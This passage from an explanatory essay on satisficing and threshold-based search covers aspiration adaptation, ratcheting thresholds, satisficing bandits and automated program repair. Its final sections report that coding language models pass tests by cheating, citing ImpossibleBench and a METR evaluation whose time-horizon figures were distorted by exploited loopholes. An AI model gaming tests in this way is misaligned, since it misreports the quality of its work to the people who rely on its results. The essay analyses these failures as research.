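A quantile threshold can always be met, and with a trusted base distribution it has the quantilizer's limit on expected harm. But it doesn't guarantee that 94% is good enough for the customer. The company also has to calculate the quantile from the planners' schedules, because if it uses the top tenth of its latest software's proposals, the threshold will rise with every upgrade.

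If the company sets the threshold from known safe plans, it always has a plan to fall back on when the search fails. It can also run the checker on those plans to see how often the checker rejects good ones. But those plans have been shown to be safe only in the conditions in which they ran, so a schedule that was safe in summer may not be safe on icy roads.

The company can use the contract to find the level it needs and the records to see what safe schedules have achieved. If the contract requires more than any of those schedules achieved, the company should expect the problems of a hard goal, and renegotiating may work better than searching longer.

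### Aspirations that adapt

Simon thought that people's thresholds move. As someone makes a series of choices, their aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He called this a vague principle and suggested that it would tend to leave only about one satisfactory option. That would partly solve his problem with the chess player, because when only one plan passes, the order in which the player considers the plans doesn't matter.

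The economist Reinhard Selten turned the idea into a theory, first with Heinz Sauermann and later in a 1998 article called *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*. Selten's 2011 lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* explained it with a firm that cares about profit and market share, whose manager has no formula for trading one against the other. Selten left the formula out because, he argued, nobody can check a large set of preferences for consistency in a reasonable time.

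Each goal has a scale with a limited number of levels, and the manager's aspiration is one level on each scale. She ranks the goals by urgency, and the ranking may change from one aspiration to another. She doesn't know which combinations are feasible, but she can find out about any particular one. She then proceeds as follows:

1. If the current aspiration is feasible, try raising the most urgent goal by one level.
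2. If that isn't feasible, try the next most urgent goal, and so on.
3. If the current aspiration isn't feasible, lower one chosen goal, the retreat variable, a level at a time until it is.
4. When the aspiration is feasible and no goal can go up, stop and carry out the plan that goes with it.

Suppose the delivery company wants deliveries on time and shifts without overtime, and starts with goals of 90% and 70%. The manager can raise the on-time goal in steps of two percentage points and the overtime-free goal in steps of ten. On-time delivery is more urgent, so she raises that goal to 92% and then 94%, and finds that 96% isn't feasible. She then raises the other goal to 80%, finds that she can't raise either goal further, and stops at 94% and 80%. If avoiding overtime had been more urgent, she might have raised that goal to 90% first, found room to raise the on-time goal once, and stopped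 at 92% and 90%. Neither result is better on both goals, and the order in which she raises the goals decides which one she gets, without her ever comparing the two.

Selten and his colleagues tested the theory with people running a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. The players chose their own goals, and a computer told them whether an aspiration was feasible and whether it could go higher. Selten reported that 92% of the final sets of goals contained more than one goal. Players mostly behaved as the theory predicts. They raised exactly one goal when there was room, lowered exactly one when the aspiration wasn't feasible, and otherwise carried out the plan. The best player, whose goals covered profit, investment in quality, and advertising in every period, earned over 94% of the highest possible profit. Players whose goals covered all three more often tended to earn more, but this is a correlation.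 Real managers also rarely have a computer that can always determine what is feasible.

Selten's manager keeps raising her standards until she can't raise any of them further, so she always ends at the edge of what is feasible. Anything she didn't list as a goal can suffer as much as it would under a maximizer. She therefore doesn't stop at good enough in the sense that people who want mild AI systems have in mind.

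### The ratchet

The simplest rule for a rising threshold is to make each accepted score the new threshold. A manager does this when she makes this year's result next year's minimum, and so does a developer who requires each new version of a system to beat the last.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the current threshold is t. The next accepted score is equally likely to be anywhere between t and 1, so on average it lands halfway. The expected gap to the maximum is therefore

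(1 − t)/2,

which is half the old gap. If the threshold starts at 0, the expected gap is 1/2 after one acceptance, 1/32 after five and about 1/1,000 after ten.

At each step the agent is an ordinary satisficer, but after 1,000 draws it holds the best plan of the 1,000, just as a maximizer would. Along the way it accepts only about 7.5 plans on average, and no single acceptance looks extreme. Each one adds an average of about 1.4 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure.

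Moving the threshold only part of the way to each accepted score slows the climb but doesn't change where it ends. If the threshold moves a tenth of the way, the expected gap shrinks by 5% with each acceptance and takes about 14 acceptances to halve. To stop the climb, the designer has to set a ceiling or keep the threshold fixed.

False accepts make the ratchet worse. Suppose correctly scored plans get at most 1, but one candidate in 1,000 gets 1.2 because of a scoring error. The search has a 63% chance of finding such a candidate within 1,000 draws. Once it accepts one, the threshold rises to 1.2 and no correctly scored plan can pass.

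### Lowering the bar

If the threshold falls after each rejection, the search is sure to accept a plan eventually. Suppose scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold starts at 0.99 and drops by 0.01 after each rejection. Compared with a threshold fixed at 0.99, this cuts the average number of draws from 100 to 12.2 and lowers the average accepted score from 0.995 to 0.94. But a fixed threshold of 0.88 gives the same average score with only 8.3 draws. The falling threshold wastes draws at the start, when it is too high, and can accept poor plans later.

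A searcher who knows the distribution of scores learns nothing from rejecting an option and so has no reason to lower the threshold, but people lower it anyway. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, studied a simulated job search in which the lowest wage worth accepting stayed the same. The lowest wage that people would accept still fell sharply over time. One explanation the paper investigates is that searchers respond to the costs they have already built up, even though nothing they do next can change those costs.

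When the searcher doesn't know the distribution, lowering the bar after failures can be reasonable, because they are evidence about what is available. She should lower the requirement openly and keep the test as strict as before. Suppose 0.1% of candidates meet the original requirement and the test passes 1% of those that don't. The chance that an accepted plan doesn't meet the requirement is then 91%. If she settles for a weaker property that 10% of candidates have, that chance falls to 8%, though the plan does less. If she keeps the original requirement and lets the test pass 5% of bad plans, it rises to 98%.

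A standard can also slip when nothing has failed. In another experiment Selten described, people ran a financial institution that was very likely to face at least one severe crisis, without knowing how many loans would default in it. Some had to set targets, such as the default rate the firm could survive, while others chose their investments directly. Those who chose directly took more and more risk as long as no crisis came, while those who set targets kept their risk steadier. Selten's explanation is that people learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods, and only those who had to state a target noticed this.

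A similar drift could occur if operators relax a safety threshold after each month without an accident. A good record with small, familiar tasks gives little information about a rare disaster. Writing the threshold down, with a rule that only new evidence about the disaster can change it, makes the drift easier to notice.

### Where people set their thresholds

In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin measured people's thresholds directly. Students chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions, so checking every option was tiresome. When 22 students had as much time as they wanted, they missed the largest amount 38% of the time, and their choices fell short of it by $3.12 a round on average. With 40 options and long sums, they missed it 65% of the time and fell short by an average of $7.12.

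To see how people searched, Caplin and colleagues ran a version with 76 other students in which the computer paid out whatever option the student had selected at a random moment. This gave students a reason to keep their best option so far selected. Most moved from lower amounts to higher ones, as they would if they worked through the options one by one. They usually stopped once they had selected an amount above a certain level. A fixed level for each type of round accounted for about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule of stopping after a fixed time didn't fit the data.

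The table gives the estimated levels. The experimenters drew the amounts from a known distribution with an average of about $4, so we can calculate how many options in a typical round would have met each level.

| Options | Threshold, short sums | Options that meet it, on average | Threshold, long sums | Options that meet it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | 0.9 | $6.36 | 2.0 |
| 20 | $11.18 | 1.2 | $9.95 | 1.7 |
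| 40 | $15.54 | 0.8 | $10.84 | 2.7 |

Thresholds were lower for the long sums, as the theory of search costs predicts, since each look takes more effort. But they also rose with the number of options, which should make no difference under that theory. With short sums, people set their thresholds at about the level that one option in the set would reach, whatever the size of the set. They may have guessed what the best option would be worth and aimed for that, which is closer to a quantile than to a reservation value.

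In the second version, the best policy was to lower the threshold over time, because later choices were less and less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that people did so. In the job-search experiment, the best threshold was constant, but people lowered theirs. Together, the two results suggest that people use rules of thumb instead of solving the stopping problem. Caplin and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their own data.

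Search order affected the results too. About 53% of the students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was further down. In another version, 21 students also tended to look at simpler sums before complicated ones. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose under time pressure, and found that people decided when to stop using a mix of optimal search and satisficing. People also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

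### Learning which options are good enough

In most of these examples, one look is enough to score a plan. But scores are often noisy, and the searcher has to try an option many times to learn how good it is. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The searcher repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and gets a random reward whose average depends on the arm.

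The usual aim is to keep regret low, meaning the total reward lost by not always picking the best arm. Satisficing regret counts only the shortfall below the threshold S, so each use of an arm with average reward r adds max(S − r, 0). Doing better than S at one time doesn't make up for doing worse at another.

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2016), in *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, gave the learner two thresholds, one for reward and one for confidence. A learner that must be certain an arm is good enough never stops exploring, and its regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. If it accepts a probability δ of being wrong, it can stop exploring after a finite time, and its regret can stay bounded. The number of trials needed grows roughly as log(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the size of the difference it has to detect. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.05% therefore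 takes about 2.5 times as many trials, while halving ε takes four times as many.

This definition of regret does not count the losses of a learner who was confident and wrong. If it did, settling permanently on one arm could make regret grow indefinitely. For example, a learner with a 1% chance of settling on an arm that falls 0.1 short would lose 0.001 per trial on average.

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, avoid this by never accepting an arm for good. Their algorithm, SELECT, works in rounds:

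1. Run an ordinary reward-maximizing algorithm for a while, then pick one of its past choices at random.
2. Use that arm a set number of times to collect data.
3. Keep using it as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward is at least S. Otherwise, start a new round with longer versions of the first two steps.

The cautious estimate after n trials is the average so far minus √(4 ln n / n), which is meant to keep the algorithm from accepting bad arms. If an arm averages 0.9 and the threshold S is 0.8, the estimate is 0.47 after 100 trials and doesn't reach 0.8 until about 3,200. Without the extra trials in the second step, the algorithm would reject nearly every good arm before it had enough data.

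If some arm's average is above S, SELECT's expected satisficing regret stays below a constant however long it runs. With K arms, the constant is roughly K divided by the gap between S and the best arm's average, and Feng and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the best of ten arms averages 0.9, raising S from 0.8 to 0.89 makes this constant about ten times larger. When an option consists of several adjustable settings, and similar settings give similar results, the worst-case regret grows much faster as S approaches the best average. With three settings, the same change in S multiplies the worst-case regret by about 10,000.

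These limits apply to the average, and a rare run could still go very badly. Feng and colleagues proved that the chance of a huge shortfall under SELECT doesn't fall fast enough for the results to count as light-tailed. Their lower bound on that chance is tiny, about 10^(−42) for 1,000 trials in their example, so it matters more for theory than for practice. They also designed a second version with more gradual rounds and a more cautious test. This version has light tails and keeps the expected shortfall bounded, and in a simulation it had fewer bad runs and a similar average shortfall. SELECT beat the alternatives in a pricing test based on real avocado sales.

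All these guarantees assume that trying an arm does no lasting harm and that the measured reward is what people care about. An unattainable threshold shows why the second assumption matters. If no arm reaches S, satisficing regret must keep growing, as Reverdy and colleagues note, so Feng and colleagues use ordinary regret instead. They prove that SELECT then does about as well as the reward-maximizing algorithm inside it, because it keeps rejecting arms and returning to that algorithm for longer and longer stretches.

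That fallback is sensible for a shop setting prices, but wrong for a designer who chose a satisficer because she didn't trust the score. If her threshold is slightly too high, the fallback brings back the maximizer she was trying to avoid. She would need a rule that makes the system stop and report failure instead.

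## What automated programming shows about accepting the first solution that passes

Automatic program repair is a practical example of a search that either accepts a plan or reports failure. The software proposes changes to a faulty program, called patches, and runs a set of tests on each patched version. It either returns the first patch that passes every test or gives up. Each patch is a plan, and passing every test is the threshold. Unlike the delivery schedules in earlier examples, patches can usually be compared with a known fix, because a developer has already corrected the same fault by hand. Researchers can therefore count how often the first patch to pass was correct.

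### GenProg's search

In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, described a repair program called GenProg, which imitates evolution. It needs tests that the faulty program already passes, which protect the features that work, and at least one test that it fails, which exposes the fault. The search then goes as follows:

1. Pick a statement in the program at random, giving ten times as much weight to statements that only the failing tests run as to statements that both kinds of test run.
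2. Delete the statement, insert another one before it, or replace it, with equal chances. New statements come from elsewhere in the same program.
3. Score each patch by the tests it passes, counting the originally failing tests double.
4. Favour the patches with better scores, combine them in pairs, and change them again.
5. Stop when a patch passes every test, or when time runs out.

Le Goues and her team ran GenProg on 105 faults from eight open-source programs, which together had over five million lines of code and about 10,000 tests. They counted a fault as repaired if GenProg's patch passed the tests, and by that standard it repaired 55. On average, a successful run took 96 minutes and cost $7.32 in rented computing. The whole experiment cost $403.

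Step 2 makes GenProg favor deleting code, although nobody designed it to. Deletion and insertion start with equal chances, but there is only one way to delete a given statement, while there may be hundreds of statements to insert before it. If there are 500 possible insertions, the deletion is 500 times as likely as any one of them. Suppose the deletion and 50 of the insertions would all pass. By the formula p(x)/p(A), a search that made only these two kinds of change would return the deletion 10 times out of 11.

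### Random search instead of evolution

In 2014, Qi, Mao and colleagues built RSRepair, which replaced GenProg's evolutionary search with random search. On 23 of the 24 faults they tested, RSRepair tried fewer patches and ran fewer tests than GenProg before it found a patch that passed. The researchers recommended checking any proposed optimizing search against a random one.

Test scores gave GenProg's evolutionary search little guidance. Most of the faults had only one failing test, so the unpatched program already passed all the others. A partial fix usually scored no better than the unpatched program, so the search did not favor it.

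This result shows that GenProg's search order was no faster than a random one at reaching a passing patch, but it doesn't show whether either program's patches were correct.

### How many accepted patches were correct

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Zichao Qi, Long and colleagues checked the patches produced by GenProg, RSRepair and a third program, AE, which searches in a fixed order. RSRepair is the work of a different Qi, Yuhua Qi.

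| Program | Search | Patches examined | Really pass the tests | Correct | Pass, but only delete functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Evolutionary | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | Random | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | Fixed order | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

The five correct GenProg patches fixed only two of the 105 faults, so the experiment cost about $200 per correct fix instead of $7.32. RSRepair's four correct patches fixed the same two faults.

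Most of the wrong patches got through because the checks were broken. One of the eight programs was the interpreter for the PHP programming language, and its test script was written in PHP. GenProg ran that script on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 patches for PHP really passed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and didn't check the image.

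The other 105 wrong GenProg patches passed every test. In a common case, only one test used a faulty feature, and deleting the feature made that test pass. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a badly written safety check from libtiff, which brought back a security hole from an earlier version.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a program that can only remove functionality, to see how well deletion alone would do. It found passing patches for 27 faults and correct ones for three. GenProg found passing patches for 18 faults, RSRepair for 10 and AE for 27, and none of them found correct patches for more faults than Kali did.

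The random search in RSRepair didn't solve this problem. Five out of six of its passing patches only deleted functionality, compared with 95% for GenProg and 81% for AE. Picking uniformly at random from the passing patches would do little better if most of them are deletions.

Making the tests stricter had a much larger effect. Qi's team repaired the broken checks, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg with the same random seeds. It returned 13 new patches for two of the faults, all of them wrong. After the team added one more test for each of those two faults, GenProg returned nothing. One explanation is that the patches GenProg can build include almost no correct ones. Getting no patch is better than installing a wrong one, but it leaves the fault unrepaired.

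### Correct patches are rare among those that pass

SPR, a later repair program, can make changes that GenProg can't, such as adding a new condition to an "if" statement. It considers patches in a fixed order its designers set by hand, starting with changes to existing conditions. Another program, Prophet, searches the same patches in an order learned from human programmers. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) used both programs to measure how many of the passing patches are correct.

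Of the 105 faults in the study, 36 turned out to be deliberate changes to what the program does and were set aside, leaving 69. For 45 of these, none of the 16 sets of candidate patches tested contained a correct one. No fault had more than four correct patches.

Wrong patches that pass are far more common than correct ones, and how common they are depends on the tests. The table pools the patches Prophet found in up to 12 hours per fault, for the 24 faults with a correct patch in at least one of the sets.

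| | PHP | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per program | 8,471 | 12 to 773 |
| Faults | 13 | 11 |
| Passing patches found | 285 | 2,564 |
| Correct patches among them | 18 | 7 |
| Share correct | 6% | 0.3% |

PHP has more than ten times as many tests as any of the other programs, and a passing patch for it was about 20 times as likely to be correct as one for the others. Some PHP faults still had ten to a hundred times as many incorrect patches that passed the tests as correct ones.

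Long and Rinard also calculated how many faults a developer would fix if she read up to ten passing patches for each fault and stopped at the first correct one. Outside PHP, where the tests were weak, she would fix 5 of the 11 faults by reading the patches in Prophet's order and 2.1 on average by reading them in a random order. For PHP, where the tests were strong, she would fix 11 of the 13 faults in Prophet's order and 10.4 in a random order. So Prophet's order more than doubled the number of correct fixes when the tests were weak and added only about 6% when they were strong.

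### An order learned from human patches

In *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, Long and Rinard trained a model on 777 patches that human programmers had written for eight open-source projects. The model estimates how likely a patch is to be correct, using features such as whether it checks a value that nearby code has just changed. Prophet tests candidate patches in order of this estimate, starting with the most likely. When Prophet repaired a program from one of the eight projects, the model was trained without that program's patches.

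In one PHP fault, the interpreter reported an error that it should have suppressed. The correct patch skips the error message and continues. Another patch returns from the function before filling in its result, and it also passes because no test checks the result in that situation. Prophet ranks the second patch lower because good human patches rarely add an early exit just before code that still needs to run.

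Long and Rinard then changed only the search order, keeping the same candidates and tests. The candidates included a correct patch for 19 of the 69 faults.

| Order | Faults where the first patch to pass was correct |
|---|---|
| Random | 7 |
| Most suspicious statements first | 8 |
| SPR's hand-written rules | 11 |
| Prophet's learned order | 15 |

The learned order did about twice as well as the random one. The random figure comes from a single run, but it is close to the calculated average. Picking with equal probability among the passing patches that Prophet found for each fault would give a correct first pick for about seven faults on average.

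Since Prophet returned a passing patch for 39 faults, 24 of the patches it returned first were wrong, or about 62%. The 39 faults fall into three groups:

| Faults | Number | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Every passing patch found was correct | 5 | None, if the search has time to reach one |
| Some passing patches were correct | 14 | SPR's order got 6 right, Prophet's got 10 |
| No correct patch among the candidates | 20 | None, because every patch that passes is wrong |

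The search order mattered for about a third of these faults. In the last group, the search could avoid a wrong answer only by rejecting every candidate, which would take a stricter test. This is a harmless version of Bensinger's hard goal, where almost no plan that succeeds is safe.

The search order sometimes mattered a great deal. For one libtiff fault, Prophet found 1,423 passing patches, only one of which was correct, and it tested that one first. A random pick among them would have been correct less than one time in a thousand. By the measure of hidden optimization used earlier, that is about 10 bits of selection for a quality that the tests didn't measure, though here the selection was deliberate and beneficial. SPR's order put the same patch third, which is a high rank among so many, but a search that stops at the first pass would not have reached it.

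A learned order can also rank correct patches too low. One of the 36 deliberate changes removed support for two-digit years. GenProg, AE and Kali all got this right by deleting the code, but Prophet didn't, because its model gives a low rank to patches that only delete code. The experiment was also limited because Long and Rinard were testing their own program and trained it only on open-source C programs like the ones it repaired. They left open whether the approach carries over to other kinds of software.

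### A wider search can find fewer correct patches

An obvious remedy for the 20 hopeless faults is to consider more candidates. Long and Rinard tried this by letting SPR and Prophet change up to 2,000 statements instead of 200 and make more kinds of changes. The number of candidates rose roughly twelvefold, and five more faults had a correct patch among them. The table shows what Prophet did with the 24 faults:

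| | Standard search | Widest search |
|---|---|---|
| A correct patch is among the candidates | 19 | 24 |
| The first patch to pass is correct | 15 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passes first | 7 | 11 |
| Nothing passes within 12 hours | 2 | 7 |

When its search was widened, Prophet fixed fewer than half as many faults, even though more of them could now be fixed. In the widest search, it ran out of time on seven faults before any patch passed, and on eleven others a wrong patch passed before it reached the correct one. The number of faults SPR fixed fell from 11 to 7. Adding options can hurt a program that stops at the first patch that passes, because a new option may come before the correct one. It could not hurt a program that had unlimited time, scored every patch perfectly and chose the best.

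### Language models that write code

Coding agents built on language models often work in a similar loop, in which they write a change, run the tests and try again if a test fails. But GenProg found its wrong patches by chance, whereas a language model may be able to read the tests and write code to pass them. So β, the chance that a wrong candidate passes, depends on how the wrong candidates are generated as well as on the test, although the false-accept formula in the previous section treats it as a property of the test alone.

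*ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates this chance by altering coding tasks so that no legitimate solution can pass. Every pass is then a false accept, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. In these experiments, the most capable models available cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more often.

A result from June 2026 shows how much this can distort a measurement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the evaluation used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

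METR usually counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR doesn't consider these figures reliable.

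Even when a fairly small share of runs involve cheating, how they are counted can change a model's measured horizon a lot if they are on long tasks. Suppose a model solves 40% of day-long tasks honestly and passes another 20% by cheating. Its 50% horizon is below a day if cheating counts as failure and above a day if it counts as success. The lower figure can be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, or too high, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

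METR detected cheating in a higher share of this model's runs than for any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. That fits the trend in *ImpossibleBench*, but the result covers only one model and one set of tasks, and the rate depends on how well METR detects cheating. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication, so the post is unlikely to overstate the problem.

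### Do stronger models return more wrong solutions?

More cheating on impossible tasks doesn't settle this for ordinary tasks, because a stronger model also writes more correct solutions. By the false-accept formula, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong falls only if the odds that an attempt is correct grow by a larger factor than the chance that a wrong attempt passes. Suppose 5% of a weaker model's wrong attempts pass the tests and 20% of a stronger model's do, and that correct solutions always pass:

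| Task | Correct attempts, weaker model | Correct attempts, stronger model | Accepted solutions that are wrong, weaker model | Accepted solutions that are wrong, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 31% | 44% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With these made-up numbers, the stronger model is more trustworthy on easy tasks but less so on hard ones. Its average could improve while its results got worse on the hardest tasks, which are also the hardest for people to check.

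More attempts make a false pass more likely on impossible tasks. With ten independent attempts, the weaker model passes an impossible task 40% of the time and the stronger one 89%. On a solvable task, extra independent attempts turn some failures into accepted solutions, some right and some wrong, but the share of accepted solutions that are wrong stays the same.

Better tests help at every level. If they caught half of the stronger model's wrong attempts, its share of wrong solutions on the hard task would fall from 44% to 29%. But a test may become less effective if the model can study it. Better tests may also not be enough if the proposer doesn't improve. When GenProg was rerun with better tests and the same proposer, the wrong patches disappeared but no correct ones replaced them.

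### From a wrong patch to a harmful plan

Tests are much weaker than proofs because a test checks one input, while a proof can cover every input that the specification describes. Of GenProg's 409 wrong patches, 304 passed because the checks were faulty, and a reliable proof checker would have rejected those if the specification had required the right output. The other 105 passed because the tests left something out. A proof checker would have rejected them only if the specification had required the features they deleted to keep working, and people who forgot to test a feature might also forget to specify it.

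A wrong patch is also very different from a dangerous plan, since most of these patches broke a feature of one program and a developer could undo the damage. Although 62% of Prophet's accepted patches were wrong, we can't infer from this what share of successful plans for an electricity grid would hurt people. A patch that changes one statement also leaves little room for the resource gathering that worries Bensinger. The studies do show how many different solutions an ordinary test can let through, and how much the search order can then affect which one is accepted.

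SPR returned a passing patch for 38 faults and Prophet for 39, but the first patch was correct for 11 faults with SPR and 15 with Prophet. The tests alone would not have revealed this difference between the two orders, which Long and Rinard could see because they had an answer key. Prophet's order worked because programmers had already fixed hundreds of similar faults. For a goal that nobody has achieved, there would be few good examples to learn from and no answer key.
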